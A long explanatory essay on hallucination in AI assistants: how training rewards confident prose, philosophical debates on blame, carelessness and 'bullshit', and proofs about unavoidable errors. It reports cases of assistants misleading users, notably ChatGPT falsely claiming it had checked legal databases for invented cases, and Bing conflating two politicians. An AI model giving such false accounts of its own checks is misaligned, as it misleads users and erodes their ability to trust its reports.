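# What AI developers owe the people who rely on their systems' answers: calibrated confidence, checkable sources and support for users' own judgment

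## What does it mean to help users judge an AI answer?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary prose. People use them to look up a drug's side effects, the meaning of a clause in a lease or the date of a battle. Some of the answers are false, and a false answer usually sounds as fluent and confident as a true one. Researchers call a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. The companies that build assistants know this happens, which raises the question of what they owe to the people who act on the answers.

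In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2025) describes asking ChatGPT 3.5, a version from 2023, about the argument from inductive risk, a well-known argument that scientists must consider the consequences of an error when they decide how much evidence is enough. The answers were sometimes quite good. He then asked how the argument relates to the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of papers. ChatGPT produced several paragraphs that were often badly wrong. In one exchange it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, a mistake anyone can catch by rereading the name. When it instead named people with the surnames James, Rudner and Douglas, a reader who did not already know the papers had no such clue that the answer might be wrong.

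Later models may do better on that question, but models still give false answers. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) cites two recent checks. In research proposals that a leading model drafted without grounding in the literature, Ghareeb and colleagues (2026) found that 44.5% of the references did not exist. In a study by Draelos and colleagues (2026), physicians judged 5% to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions unsafe. The two figures measure different failures under different conditions, so neither is a general error rate.

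### Who builds an assistant, and how

An AI answer involves three parties. The developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, trains a model and decides how it behaves by default. The deployer is a business or public body that offers a model to the public in its own product or service, as an airline does when it puts a chatbot on its help page. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT. The user is the person who asks the question. Developers control the training, deployers control much of what appears around the answer on the screen, and users mostly see the finished text.

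In pretraining, the first of two training stages, the developer runs the model over a huge collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it gets better at predicting the next word. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability. By predicting one word after another, it can write whole pages. Much of what people write is true, so much of what the model writes is true as well, but pretraining rewards likely text and doesn't separately test whether it is true.

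Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. People rate the model's answers, or a program scores them (for example, by checking a sum or running code), and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The developer can ask raters to judge manner as much as accuracy. Magnus mentions workers in Kenya whom OpenAI hired through a subcontractor to tag offensive passages, so that the model's output would become more decent. A rater who does not check the facts may give a high score to a clear, complete and confident answer even if it is wrong. Some false answers survive post-training for partly mathematical reasons.

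### How people judge what others tell them

Long before chatbots, people had to decide whether to believe things they could not check for themselves. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which means judging whether a source and its message deserve belief. They reason that a listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect on the listener, and a falsehood will sometimes do that better. Unless listeners could limit the damage from falsehoods, listening would stop being worth the risk.

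Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people stroll among strangers without hesitation because everyone keeps some watch on where others are going and pays closer attention when somebody lurches.

Vigilance depends partly on judging whether the speaker is both competent and benevolent, meaning that she has genuine information and intends to share it. A speaker who is indifferent to the truth fails the second condition, just as a malicious one does. Whether a speaker meets both conditions depends on the subject and the occasion. In the paper's example, one may trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less when she has one to sell. Judging this carefully takes effort, so people often rely on quick general impressions. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov (2006), people rated a stranger's trustworthiness after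 seeing a photograph for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings given with no time limit.

Listeners also test the message. To understand a sentence, they recall related beliefs, and if they find a conflict, they look more closely. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Medical training takes many years, so either Lucy is mistaken or Gil isn't a doctor, and you will give up whichever belief you hold less firmly.

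Reputation also gives a speaker a reason to be careful when she deals with the same people again and again, because misleading them now will hurt her later. It works less well among strangers, because many reputations spread only because people repeat them. Institutions partly make up for this by examining and certifying doctors, judges and accountants.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues doubted that people are this watchful. They held that the mind accepts a statement first and examines it afterwards, if at all. They showed volunteers supposed facts about Hopi vocabulary, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When they distracted volunteers during the signal, the volunteers later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues answer that these statements didn't matter to the volunteers. When Hasson and colleagues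 (2005) ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. People who ask an assistant a question generally care about the answer, so if Sperber and colleagues are right, they bring some vigilance to it, but they have little to judge it by.

### What becomes of the cues

AI answers are hard to judge for reasons beyond the lack of a human author. Magnus points out that he readily believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. He knows the page may be wrong but plans around it anyway, and he asks whether a chatbot deserves even this modest trust. The shop's page makes one narrow kind of statement, normally drawn from stock records, and customers can learn how often it is wrong. An assistant, by contrast, makes statements about anything, and its reliability varies by topic.

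Style used to be a fair sign of competence. Magnus observes that someone who has learned to write like a physicist has usually picked up some physics on the way, so readers can treat the style as evidence of the knowledge. A language model, however, learns the style directly from text. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) similarly argues, in economic terms, that polished writing once separated the competent from the rest because it took effort to produce, and that a machine has removed most of that effort.

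Confidence misleads in a similar way. Kubsch cites work by Tenney and colleagues (2007) in which people preferred a confident source until an error showed that its confidence was unearned. Users of an assistant can make that correction only if they notice the error. Hedging words are also less helpful from an assistant than from a person. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use expressions of doubt fairly consistently, and language models probably do not.

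Honesty is harder to apply, because sincerity requires speakers to say what they believe, and Magnus holds that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense. He classes everything they write, including true statements, as "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning words produced without concern for their truth. A serious objection to his picture of a system that has only words comes from work by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a language model on written records of Othello games and found evidence that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that this model had seen only Othello games, whereas a chatbot's training text on any subject is mixed in with everything else that people have written. The dispute about what goes on inside these systems remains open, but users cannot settle it by reading an answer, and their position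 is much the same either way. Developers' motives still matter, because they have a commercial reason to make answers that people like.

Checking whether the message is plausible still works best. This test showed that Popper was out of place in a thesis named after Rudner. But it works mainly for rejecting answers. A plausible remark from a sincere person gives some reason to believe it, but Magnus argues that a chatbot's plausible remark does not, because nothing separates its guesses from its assertions. The test also depends on what the reader already knows, as Kubsch shows with a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The correct answer is that some of the energy of motion turns into heat and sound when the ball deforms against the floor. Any student who has learned that energy does not vanish will reject the answer that each bounce "uses up" energy. A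 third answer uses real physics vocabulary, invoking the work-energy theorem and blaming gravity for dissipating energy while the ball rises. To reject it, the student must work out that gravity gives back on the way down exactly the energy it took on the way up.

A reader can also test a source on topics they know and then trust it on topics they don't. This is sensible with a human expert, since it would be an odd coincidence if her knowledge ran out just where the reader's did. The method fails in the example from 2023, where ChatGPT gave a good answer about inductive risk just before a bad one about the thesis. The earlier question even helped cause the bad answer, since ChatGPT replied that it had no information when Magnus asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation.

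Asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer is a weak check. In the summer of 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court decisions that did not exist. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do. Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots is little better. A chatbot can still save time by finding an answer that the user then confirms in traditional sources, so I think Magnus goes too far in adding that a user who consults those sources hardly needs the chatbot.

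Finally, a developer has a reputation to protect, but that reputation covers an enormous number of answers and is little help in judging any one of them. Magnus argues that even a published accuracy rate would help only a little, because rates differ by model, topic and phrasing, and because the developer may change the model between two conversations. Sperber and colleagues noted in 2010 that people trusted Google's ranking without knowing how it worked, yet could still judge each page on the list. This is harder with an assistant, which combines its material into a single answer. Citations help readers trace some of that material, but Kubsch warns that an invented reference looks the same on the page as a real one.

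Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, argued in 2020 that people are generally hard to deceive. Kubsch accepts this for human speakers, whose reputations suffer when their confidence is misplaced, but denies that it applies to AI systems whose makers train them towards what readers prefer. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) proposes a similar hypothesis, that the training that makes assistants useful may also give them features that people's vigilance doesn't catch. Kubsch's and Maynard's papers are both theoretical, and Kubsch concedes that nobody has yet tested vigilance, as a measured disposition, in the situation that matters most, where the AI is confidently wrong.

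### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

Engineers faced a version of this problem with automation in aircraft, ships and factories. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* likewise failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and losing their benefits. Following Parasuraman and Riley (1997), Lee and See call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. They made "appropriate reliance" the goal of design.

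They also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Trust is an expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. One can exist without the other, as when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on.

Overreliance on AI means believing or acting on a wrong answer, while appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Lee and See's idea of specificity explains why appropriate reliance is hard. Trust has high specificity when it tracks how capable a particular function is at a particular moment, and low specificity when a person holds a single opinion of the whole system. Someone who thinks "ChatGPT is pretty reliable" has low-specificity trust, which doesn't help them judge whether the answer in front of them is right.

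If an assistant answers 90 questions in 100 correctly, a user who accepts every answer believes 10 falsehoods, while a user who rejects every answer avoids those but loses 90 correct answers. A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes pushes users towards rejecting answers without helping them identify the 10 wrong ones. It may not even change their behaviour much. *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites Spearing and colleagues (2025), who found that advance warnings lowered people's overall trust in an AI system but not their reliance on particular misleading articles. To accept fewer wrong answers and also reject fewer right ones, users need a cue that differs between the two.

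Kubsch assesses readers by how they use the evidence they have, whereas appropriate reliance, as defined above, depends only on the outcome. By Kubsch's standard, a reader who accepts a true claim because it sounded confident has judged badly, and one who accepts a false claim has judged well if nothing gave her reason to doubt it. The two standards conflict when an assistant offers no useful cue, because even a careful user can then end up believing something false.

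### Four candidate duties

Kubsch concludes that lasting protection has to come from the user, because a safeguard in one product stops working when the user moves to another. He adds that explanations, confidence displays and prompts to think have reduced overreliance in some experiments but have also led people to accept more wrong answers. This is a good argument for teaching vigilance, but it does not excuse developers from giving users information they can use to judge an answer. Whether developers are to blame when they fail to do so needs a separate argument.

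Helping users judge an AI answer might involve four main duties. A developer might have to show uncertainty, so that users can see how likely an answer is to be correct. It might have to build assistants that abstain, meaning they decline to answer or say "I don't know" instead of guessing. It might owe users source faithfulness, meaning that a cited source supports the statement beside it. And it might have to make answers easy to check, so that checking one takes less work than finding it from scratch.

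## Are developers to blame when a fluent answer misleads?

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how much notice she must give before moving out. It replies in one clear sentence that she must give a month. The correct answer is two months, so she has to pay an extra month's rent. The assistant phrases its correct answers the same way, so nothing in the wording gives her a reason to check.

The bad result alone doesn't make the developer blameworthy. On a common view in ethics, people are to blame for a harm if they helped to cause it, could have foreseen it, had control over it and had a reasonable alternative. The developer helped to cause the tenant's loss by building and releasing the system that wrote the sentence. The tenant also helped to cause it by acting without checking, but one person's contribution doesn't cancel another's. The other three conditions are harder to settle.

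### Foresight, control and alternatives

Philosophers have argued about foresight and control in learning machines for two decades. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, retells an example from Matthias (2004) about an office lift that learns from traffic patterns how to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this, because the lift had changed its own settings after it went into operation. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, a case where people look for someone to hold responsible and nobody fits. But he allowed that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly describing the danger in the manual.

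The tenant's case divides in the same way. Nobody at the company read her question or chose the words "one month", and no engineer could have listed in advance every question that the model would get wrong, so the developer has a fair excuse for this one sentence. But the developer has no such excuse for presenting every answer in the same confident tone, because it can predict the effect of that policy across many answers. If an assistant answers a million questions a day and gets 90% right, it gives about 100,000 false answers a day, and the developer can know this without knowing which answers are false.

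Companies also publicly warn users about errors. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) collects the notices that accompany popular assistants, including a warning that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts". Such a notice shows that the company foresaw the errors, whether or not the notice helps its defence.

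Developers can only partly control a model's tone. A model learns fluent prose from its training text whether or not anyone wants it to sound sure of itself. But Wachter and colleagues describe false and oversimplified answers as, strictly speaking, an effect of design choices, because providers weigh truthfulness against other goals such as helpfulness, profitability and customer adoption. They cite evidence that raters prefer assertive answers and answers that match what they already believe, so training on those ratings tends to strengthen the confident tone. Developers also write the raters' instructions and design the screen on which the answer appears, and could use both to counter that tendency.

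Whether a developer is to blame depends mostly on what it could reasonably have done instead. Every assistant makes errors, so the fair comparison is with one that makes just as many but marks its doubtful answers. Suppose a developer could sort 100 answers into 80 that look secure, of which 78 are correct, and 20 that look doubtful, of which 12 are correct. Ten answers are wrong, and 8 of those are among the doubtful ones. A user with time to check 20 answers could catch those 8 errors if the doubtful answers were marked, but would catch only 2 on average if all 100 sounded alike and she picked 20 at random. A developer that could sort its answers this well but chose not to show the result would bear some blame for the 6 extra errors she misses, even if it could not have prevented the errors themselves.

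Those figures are invented, and how well real systems can sort their answers is an empirical question. The philosopher Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives a small example of a product that improved. In October 2023 she gave ChatGPT a prompt about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. It produced a detailed story in which photographers captured the scene and Major climbed out soaked but smiling. In November it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of any such incident. Fisher doesn't claim to know what caused the change, and one prompt is weak evidence because these systems pick partly at random among likely words. Still, the second reply makes it harder to argue that the first was an unavoidable result of using a language model.

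The argument applies only to the extent that an assistant presents its reliable and doubtful answers alike. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2024 that responses rarely included any signal of confidence. If a newer assistant reliably marks its doubtful answers, its developer has a good defence.

### Carelessness, indifference or negligence

Critics of the way chatbots treat truth disagree about what the fault is. Wachter and colleagues call it carelessness. They define careless speech as text that a model produces in response to a factual prompt, that an average user would reasonably take to be truthful, and that has at least one of several defects. It may contain a false statement, leave out vital context or draw on a single school of thought. It may also lack references or any sign of uncertainty, or cite a source that doesn't support it or that it summarises wrongly.

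In December 2023, Bing's assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, was asked why Boris Johnson had been indicted. He had never been indicted, but the assistant described a political scandal and linked to a *Financial Times* article. The article discussed the recent troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump, and the answer mixed up facts about the two men.

Even a true answer can be careless under this definition, for example if the model presents a lucky guess as an established fact. The concept therefore fits the policy of uniform confidence, which is a fault in how answers appear as well as in what they contain. Wachter and colleagues regard care as a human quality, so they attribute the carelessness to the companies' decisions and not to the model. They worry more about small errors that only an expert would notice than about spectacular fabrications. Such errors misinform readers, and over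 the years they may also degrade public knowledge as people repeat them and developers train new models on text that contains them.

Wachter and colleagues want the law to require providers of general-purpose models to minimise careless speech. This duty is weaker than the "duty to tell the truth" in their title, and has to be, because they also hold that models built to predict text will inevitably produce some careless speech. But their definition of careless speech is too broad to be a basis for blame. Nearly every short answer leaves something out, and a doctor who gives a patient a two-sentence explanation has usually done nothing wrong. Wachter and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular output is careless. Developers are most clearly to blame for defects that deprive users of the chance to notice an error, such as a missing sign of doubt or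 a reference that doesn't support the claim.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, like Magnus, argue that chatbots produce bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They separate "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. They are confident that chatbots produce at least the soft kind, because chatbots cannot care about anything, including truth.

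Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer the word "bullshit" to "hallucination" partly because of how the words affect blame, as they explain in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion piece in Scientific American. "Hallucination" suggests a passing fault in something that normally perceives the world, as when Macbeth's normally reliable eyesight fails him and he sees a dagger in the air. But a chatbot produces false answers in the same way as true ones. They add that people who treat the program as an agent may shift blame away from its programmers and those who use it.

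Fisher points out that "bullshit" has a similar problem. Indifference is normally a state of mind, and saying something normally requires an intention to say it. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. If language models have no minds, it is a mistake to describe them as indifferent speakers. To avoid this problem, Fisher proposes that a model bullshits when it responds to a factual prompt with a statement without first assessing whether it is true. This definition describes a process that developers can change, so she concludes that models can bullshit but don't have to.

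Wachter and colleagues reject the label for another reason. Developers add constraints meant to steer models towards true answers, so the resulting system isn't wholly unconcerned with truth. This matters for blame, which depends on what the people at the company did and cared about. A company that spends heavily on accuracy isn't indifferent to truth, but it may well be careless towards its users if it gives them no way to tell good answers from bad ones.

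Human societies discourage lying through social norms and laws against defamation, perjury and fraud. Penalties for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, which is hard to look for in a machine. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues set attitude aside and propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. Suppose the assistant's information made a one-month notice period only 60% likely. It would be negligent to state that period flatly, but not to write, on the same information, that the period is probably a month and that the tenant should check her lease. If the information had made one month 99.9% likely, the false answer would have been bad luck rather than negligence.

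People can therefore use the standard to judge which false answers deserve criticism without guessing at intentions. It also gives developers a reason to show uncertainty, since an honest "probably" makes an unacceptable statement acceptable. But somebody has to decide how much risk of error is acceptable, and the right level for a pub quiz is far too high for a drug dose.

### Who stands behind the answer?

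When a person makes a false statement, others normally hold the speaker responsible. In Löhr's example, someone who tells another person that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to that listener to be right and to have a good reason for saying so. Normally only the listener can demand an explanation. The tenant received a sentence that looked like such a statement, but the assistant cannot owe her anything in the ordinary sense, and no human being made the statement to her.

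Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, considers this problem for programs such as route planners, which turn data into spoken or written sentences. He thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion or a promise, so the responsibility must lie with people or companies, or else with nobody. His solution is proxy speech, in which a company can answer for what its program says. In his analogy, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy wholewheat flour. She deals with the details in the shop, but he answers for the purchase.

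Nickel doesn't think this happens automatically. In serious matters, law or custom has to settle who is responsible for the machine, because otherwise a company may use the program to escape its obligations. He imagines a company whose airline-ticket system misses a price rise. The company then claims that it isn't bound by the sales because they didn't reflect its intentions.

Löhr accepts the proxy account for purchases but not for conversation. He imagines "Alexa 2.0", a home assistant that keeps learning from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. If Alexa wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to resent Amazon, which had no control over the remark and had warned her that the device needed time to learn. Amazon becomes liable if the errors continue for months, because it has then sold a defective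 product. Until then, Löhr sees a "speech act responsibility gap", in which someone should answer for a statement but nobody can. He would rather extend the concept of responsibility to some chatbots than conclude that they don't really speak.

That extension would do little for the tenant, because an assistant cannot refund her rent. In a passage that Löhr quotes, Butlin and Viebahn observe that losing credibility does not punish a system without interests of its own. The Alexa example also depends on a device that learns after the sale. A developer that trains one model and offers it to everyone cannot say that the model is still learning about this particular customer.

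Löhr is nevertheless right that the proxy account fits general assistants badly. Nickel was writing about systems with narrow tasks, and his comparison with Lisa depends on that. Bart gave Lisa an errand, which limited what she could do in his name, and a program that sells tickets has a similarly limited task. An assistant that answers questions about anything has no such limit, and its developer never agreed to stand behind its answers about notice periods, for example.

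The gap matters less for the developer's policy than for the single answer, because a person can mislead others without asserting anything. If a landlord installs a boiler gauge that he knows sometimes sticks, he is partly to blame when his tenants trust a wrong reading, even though he told them nothing about that day's pressure. Löhr's own position allows for this kind of blame, since he holds companies responsible for defective products.

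Nickel's account also helps show when the policy becomes worse than careless. He describes a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a navigation system to misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. Since the system's function is to give the fastest route, he counts its directions as insincere by design. A truthful system whose engineers never thought of making it anything else is at the other extreme. A developer that overlooked the effect of a confident tone has not behaved like the coffee retailer, but one that tested a version with honest signs of doubt, saw that it helped users avoid errors, and dropped it because users enjoyed it less would have come much closer.

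### The case against blame

When two publishers took Google to court in Germany because its AI summaries had falsely described their companies as scams, Google argued that users had read that AI can make mistakes and should know not to trust it blindly. Adults may choose to use fallible tools, and someone who knowingly accepts a risk has a weaker complaint when things go wrong. Some warnings are also fairly detailed. In its notices for Gemini, Google told users to double-check responses, offered a button that searched the web for supporting or conflicting pages, and explained that the button could also mislead them.

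Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, replies with a story about a friend who confidently gives him directions to a new restaurant, adding that he is only human and nobody is perfect. The directions are completely wrong. Boyd thinks the friend still owes him an apology, because someone seriously worried about saying something false would have withdrawn the statement or not made it. The friend could have added the same caveat to any statement, so Boyd learned nothing from it about these directions. A general notice under an AI answer has the same weakness, whatever its effect on users' behaviour.

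The objection is still strong when the warning is specific. If the assistant had told the tenant that notice periods vary and that it had not seen her lease, she would have had little to complain about. The objection is also strong against professionals whose job includes checking, such as the lawyers who cited invented cases in 2023. And Boyd's friend made the statement himself, whereas no one at the company did so to the tenant, so the comparison supports blaming developers for the confident presentation more than for each wrong answer.

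Defenders of developers can also argue that the tool does more good than harm. Many people who ask an assistant about a lease cannot afford a lawyer. If 90 answers in 100 are right, most of those people may be better off than with no answer, and a developer that scared them away would do harm too. This is a good reason to release the assistant, but it doesn't justify every feature. An assistant could indicate how uncertain its answers are, just as a useful medicine comes with a leaflet about its side effects. Wachter and colleagues would add that counting only the benefits to individuals leaves out the slow damage to shared knowledge, although they admit this damage is hard to measure.

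Usefulness is a stronger defence if expressing doubt makes an assistant less useful. An assistant that hedges every sentence or refuses every difficult question could leave tenants worse informed than one that sounds sure and is usually right. If those were the only options, a developer could reasonably choose the confident one.

Nobody at the company wanted the tenant to believe a falsehood, so the answer wasn't a lie in the ordinary sense, and the developer is less to blame than a company that plants false answers for profit. But people can also deserve blame for the risks they take. A driver who looks at his phone doesn't mean to hit anyone, but he is at fault if he does. Lack of intent excuses a developer most when it has also taken proper care. If an official website gave the wrong notice period and the assistant repeated it with a correct citation, the developer may not be to blame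 at all.

The objection to a legal duty concerns what would happen if governments acted on the blame. A duty to tell the truth needs someone to decide what is true. Either companies would do this for their users or the state would do it for the companies, and both have interests of their own. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that political interests could capture the bodies that evaluate AI systems and use them for censorship and propaganda. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online question-and-answer session, a participant asked how they would tell whether politicians and chief executives inspired by their paper would push AI systems away from falsehood or towards it. One suggestion in a discussion thread about *Truthful AI* was to have several competing evaluators, though there was a worry that they would divide the internet into rival propaganda regimes. Another was to let people choose whether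 to adopt a standard, and whose.

Developers already act as arbiters when they choose what raters reward and which subjects a model avoids. Wachter and colleagues warn that restrictions meant to prevent offensive output can also stop a model from discussing historical violence against ethnic groups. Developers would still be making these choices even if they were free of any duty.

A narrower duty would also need less arbitration. An examiner can test whether an assistant's confidence matches its accuracy by asking questions with settled answers, such as notice periods, dates and standard doses, and can check whether a citation supports a sentence by reading the source. Neither test requires an official view on a disputed war or a new scientific theory. The objection remains strong against the wider duty that Wachter and colleagues propose, which would have models draw on a representative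 range of sources, because someone would have to decide which views to include. Even the narrow tests carry some risk, since a developer that has to pass them will train its model towards the answers that examiners accept, including any wrong ones.

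## If some false answers are unavoidable, what can developers still owe?

Developers of any assistant might also defend themselves by citing several mathematical proofs, published since 2023, that people often sum up as "hallucination is inevitable". If nobody could build an assistant that never gives a false answer, it seems unfair to blame a company for failing to build one. But the proofs concern different kinds of model and question, so how far they support this defence depends on what each one assumes.

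### A question built to defeat the model

The most general result comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They replace the real world with a formal one in which every question has exactly one correct answer. They define a language model as any computer program that returns an answer to every question. Its developer can train it on any number of correct examples. The model counts as hallucinating if, however long it trains, it always gets at least one question wrong.

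Their proof uses diagonalisation, which the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list every model in some class, at every stage of its training, as model 0, model 1 and so on, and number every possible question in the same way. They then imagine a world where the correct answer to question 0 differs from model 0's reply, the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's reply, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question in that world.

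The result becomes stronger if the correct answer to question 5 differs from the replies of all models 0 through 5, and the other questions follow the same pattern. Model 5 then gets question 5 and every later question wrong, so it makes infinitely many errors. The argument works for any class of models that a program could list, which includes all the language models in use. It also works for a single model, since a list can have just one entry.

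The proof shows that for any model there is some world in which it gives false answers. It doesn't show that we live in that world, or how often a model errs in ours. Xu and colleagues do give some natural examples of tasks that existing models must fail. One is to list every string of a given length using two letters, which few users need to do. There are more than a thousand trillion such strings of length 50, and the number doubles with each extra letter, so a model whose computing time grows more slowly than that must eventually fail.

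In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu, who is not one of those three researchers, raises three objections. First, anyone would be wrong if the correct answers changed to contradict them, so he doesn't count such errors as hallucinations. Second, real questions and answers have a limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and a developer with enough data could in theory cover them all. Third, real questions often have several acceptable answers, and "I don't know" differs from the correct answer but isn't false. The three researchers accept part of the last point. They say that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their result applies only to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data.

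*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the theorem but argues that it has no practical importance, because the infinitely many questions a model gets wrong can together make up a tiny share of queries. Suppose half of all queries are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong makes infinitely many errors, but only about one query in a million gets a wrong answer. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the correct answers are, a suitable training method can bring the probability of a false answer arbitrarily close to zero.

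Their proof uses a deliberately crude program that memorises the questions and answers in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. With enough data, the training set covers nearly every question users will ask. But every training answer must be correct, the training questions must resemble the ones users ask, and the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters. A developer could need less data by exploiting the patterns in real language, which the proof ignores.

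Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is responsible, not the diagonal argument. I find this convincing as a reply to Xu and colleagues, but it doesn't show that any company could obtain good enough data. A statistically negligible error can also matter a great deal to the person who receives it. If a system gives a million answers a day, an error rate of one in 10,000 produces 100 false ones. Suzuki and colleagues accept that whether a small error rate is tolerable can depend on the use.

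### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimate an error rate for base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training. They focus on what they call arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. In their example, a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a restaurant last Tuesday. If the training data doesn't mention her lunch, a model can't work out what she ate from patterns in the data.

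The argument starts from a statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist records 1,000 animals on an island, and 50 belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that the next animal belongs to a species new to her is then about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Similarly, if 5% of the facts in a model's training data appear exactly once, about 5% of the facts in future text will be missing from that data.

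The next step depends on calibration, which here means that the model's probabilities match how often statements occur in real text. If new facts make up 5% of real text, a calibrated model will devote about 5% of its output to statements it has not seen. But it can't tell which of those are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, since for every lunch that Alexa ate there are thousands that she didn't. Nearly all of that 5% will therefore be false. In one version of the result, the following holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

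hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. If half of the facts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model will get roughly half of its statements about lunches wrong.

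Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data contains no errors, each document states at most one fact, the world never changes, and nobody asks the model a question. Real conditions are often harder, so real error rates may be higher. They also assume that no unseen statement is predictably more likely than the others. When that assumption is false, the model can make fewer errors. For example, if Alexa eats the same lunch every Tuesday, a model can learn her habit. *Innovation* (2026), a later mathematical paper, notes that a version of the bound with weaker assumptions no longer implies a minimum error rate above zero once the training set is too large compared with the number of unseen statements.

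Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their result concerns calibrated base models, and post-training can reduce false answers by making a model less calibrated. The result also doesn't imply errors about facts that follow a rule, such as sums, or about facts that appear many times. The title of a published article usually appears on its author's website, in library catalogues and in other articles, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent references. A developer therefore can't use this theorem to excuse research proposals in which nearly half the references did not exist. Those errors may come from a model's limited capacity to store titles, and a database of publications could help to correct them.

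### Why writing is harder than judging

Kalai and Vempala later worked with two researchers at OpenAI, where Kalai had moved, to extend the argument to other errors, to question-answering models and to models that can say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) presented the result, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

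They argue that a model that can't reliably recognise valid statements will not reliably write them. Imagine a quiz in which half the items come from the training text, which contains only valid statements, and the other half are errors chosen at random. The task is to sort them. A base model can take this quiz because it gives every statement a probability. Statements above a certain threshold count as "valid" and the rest as "error". The researchers prove that

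err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where:

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz items that the model puts in the wrong group ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?").
- |V| is the number of valid statements, including "I don't know".
- |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The threshold in the quiz is a probability of 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

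Suppose a base model answers questions about birthdays and sorts 10% of the quiz items wrongly. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. If δ is 0.01, the bound is 2 × 0.10 − 0.005 − 0.01, or about 0.18, so at least 18% of the model's answers about birthdays will be false.

The proof considers the two kinds of mistake in the quiz separately. If the model rates a false statement as valid, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The quiz spreads half its items evenly over all the errors, so the same statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz. The model therefore writes the statement more than twice as often as the quiz includes it.

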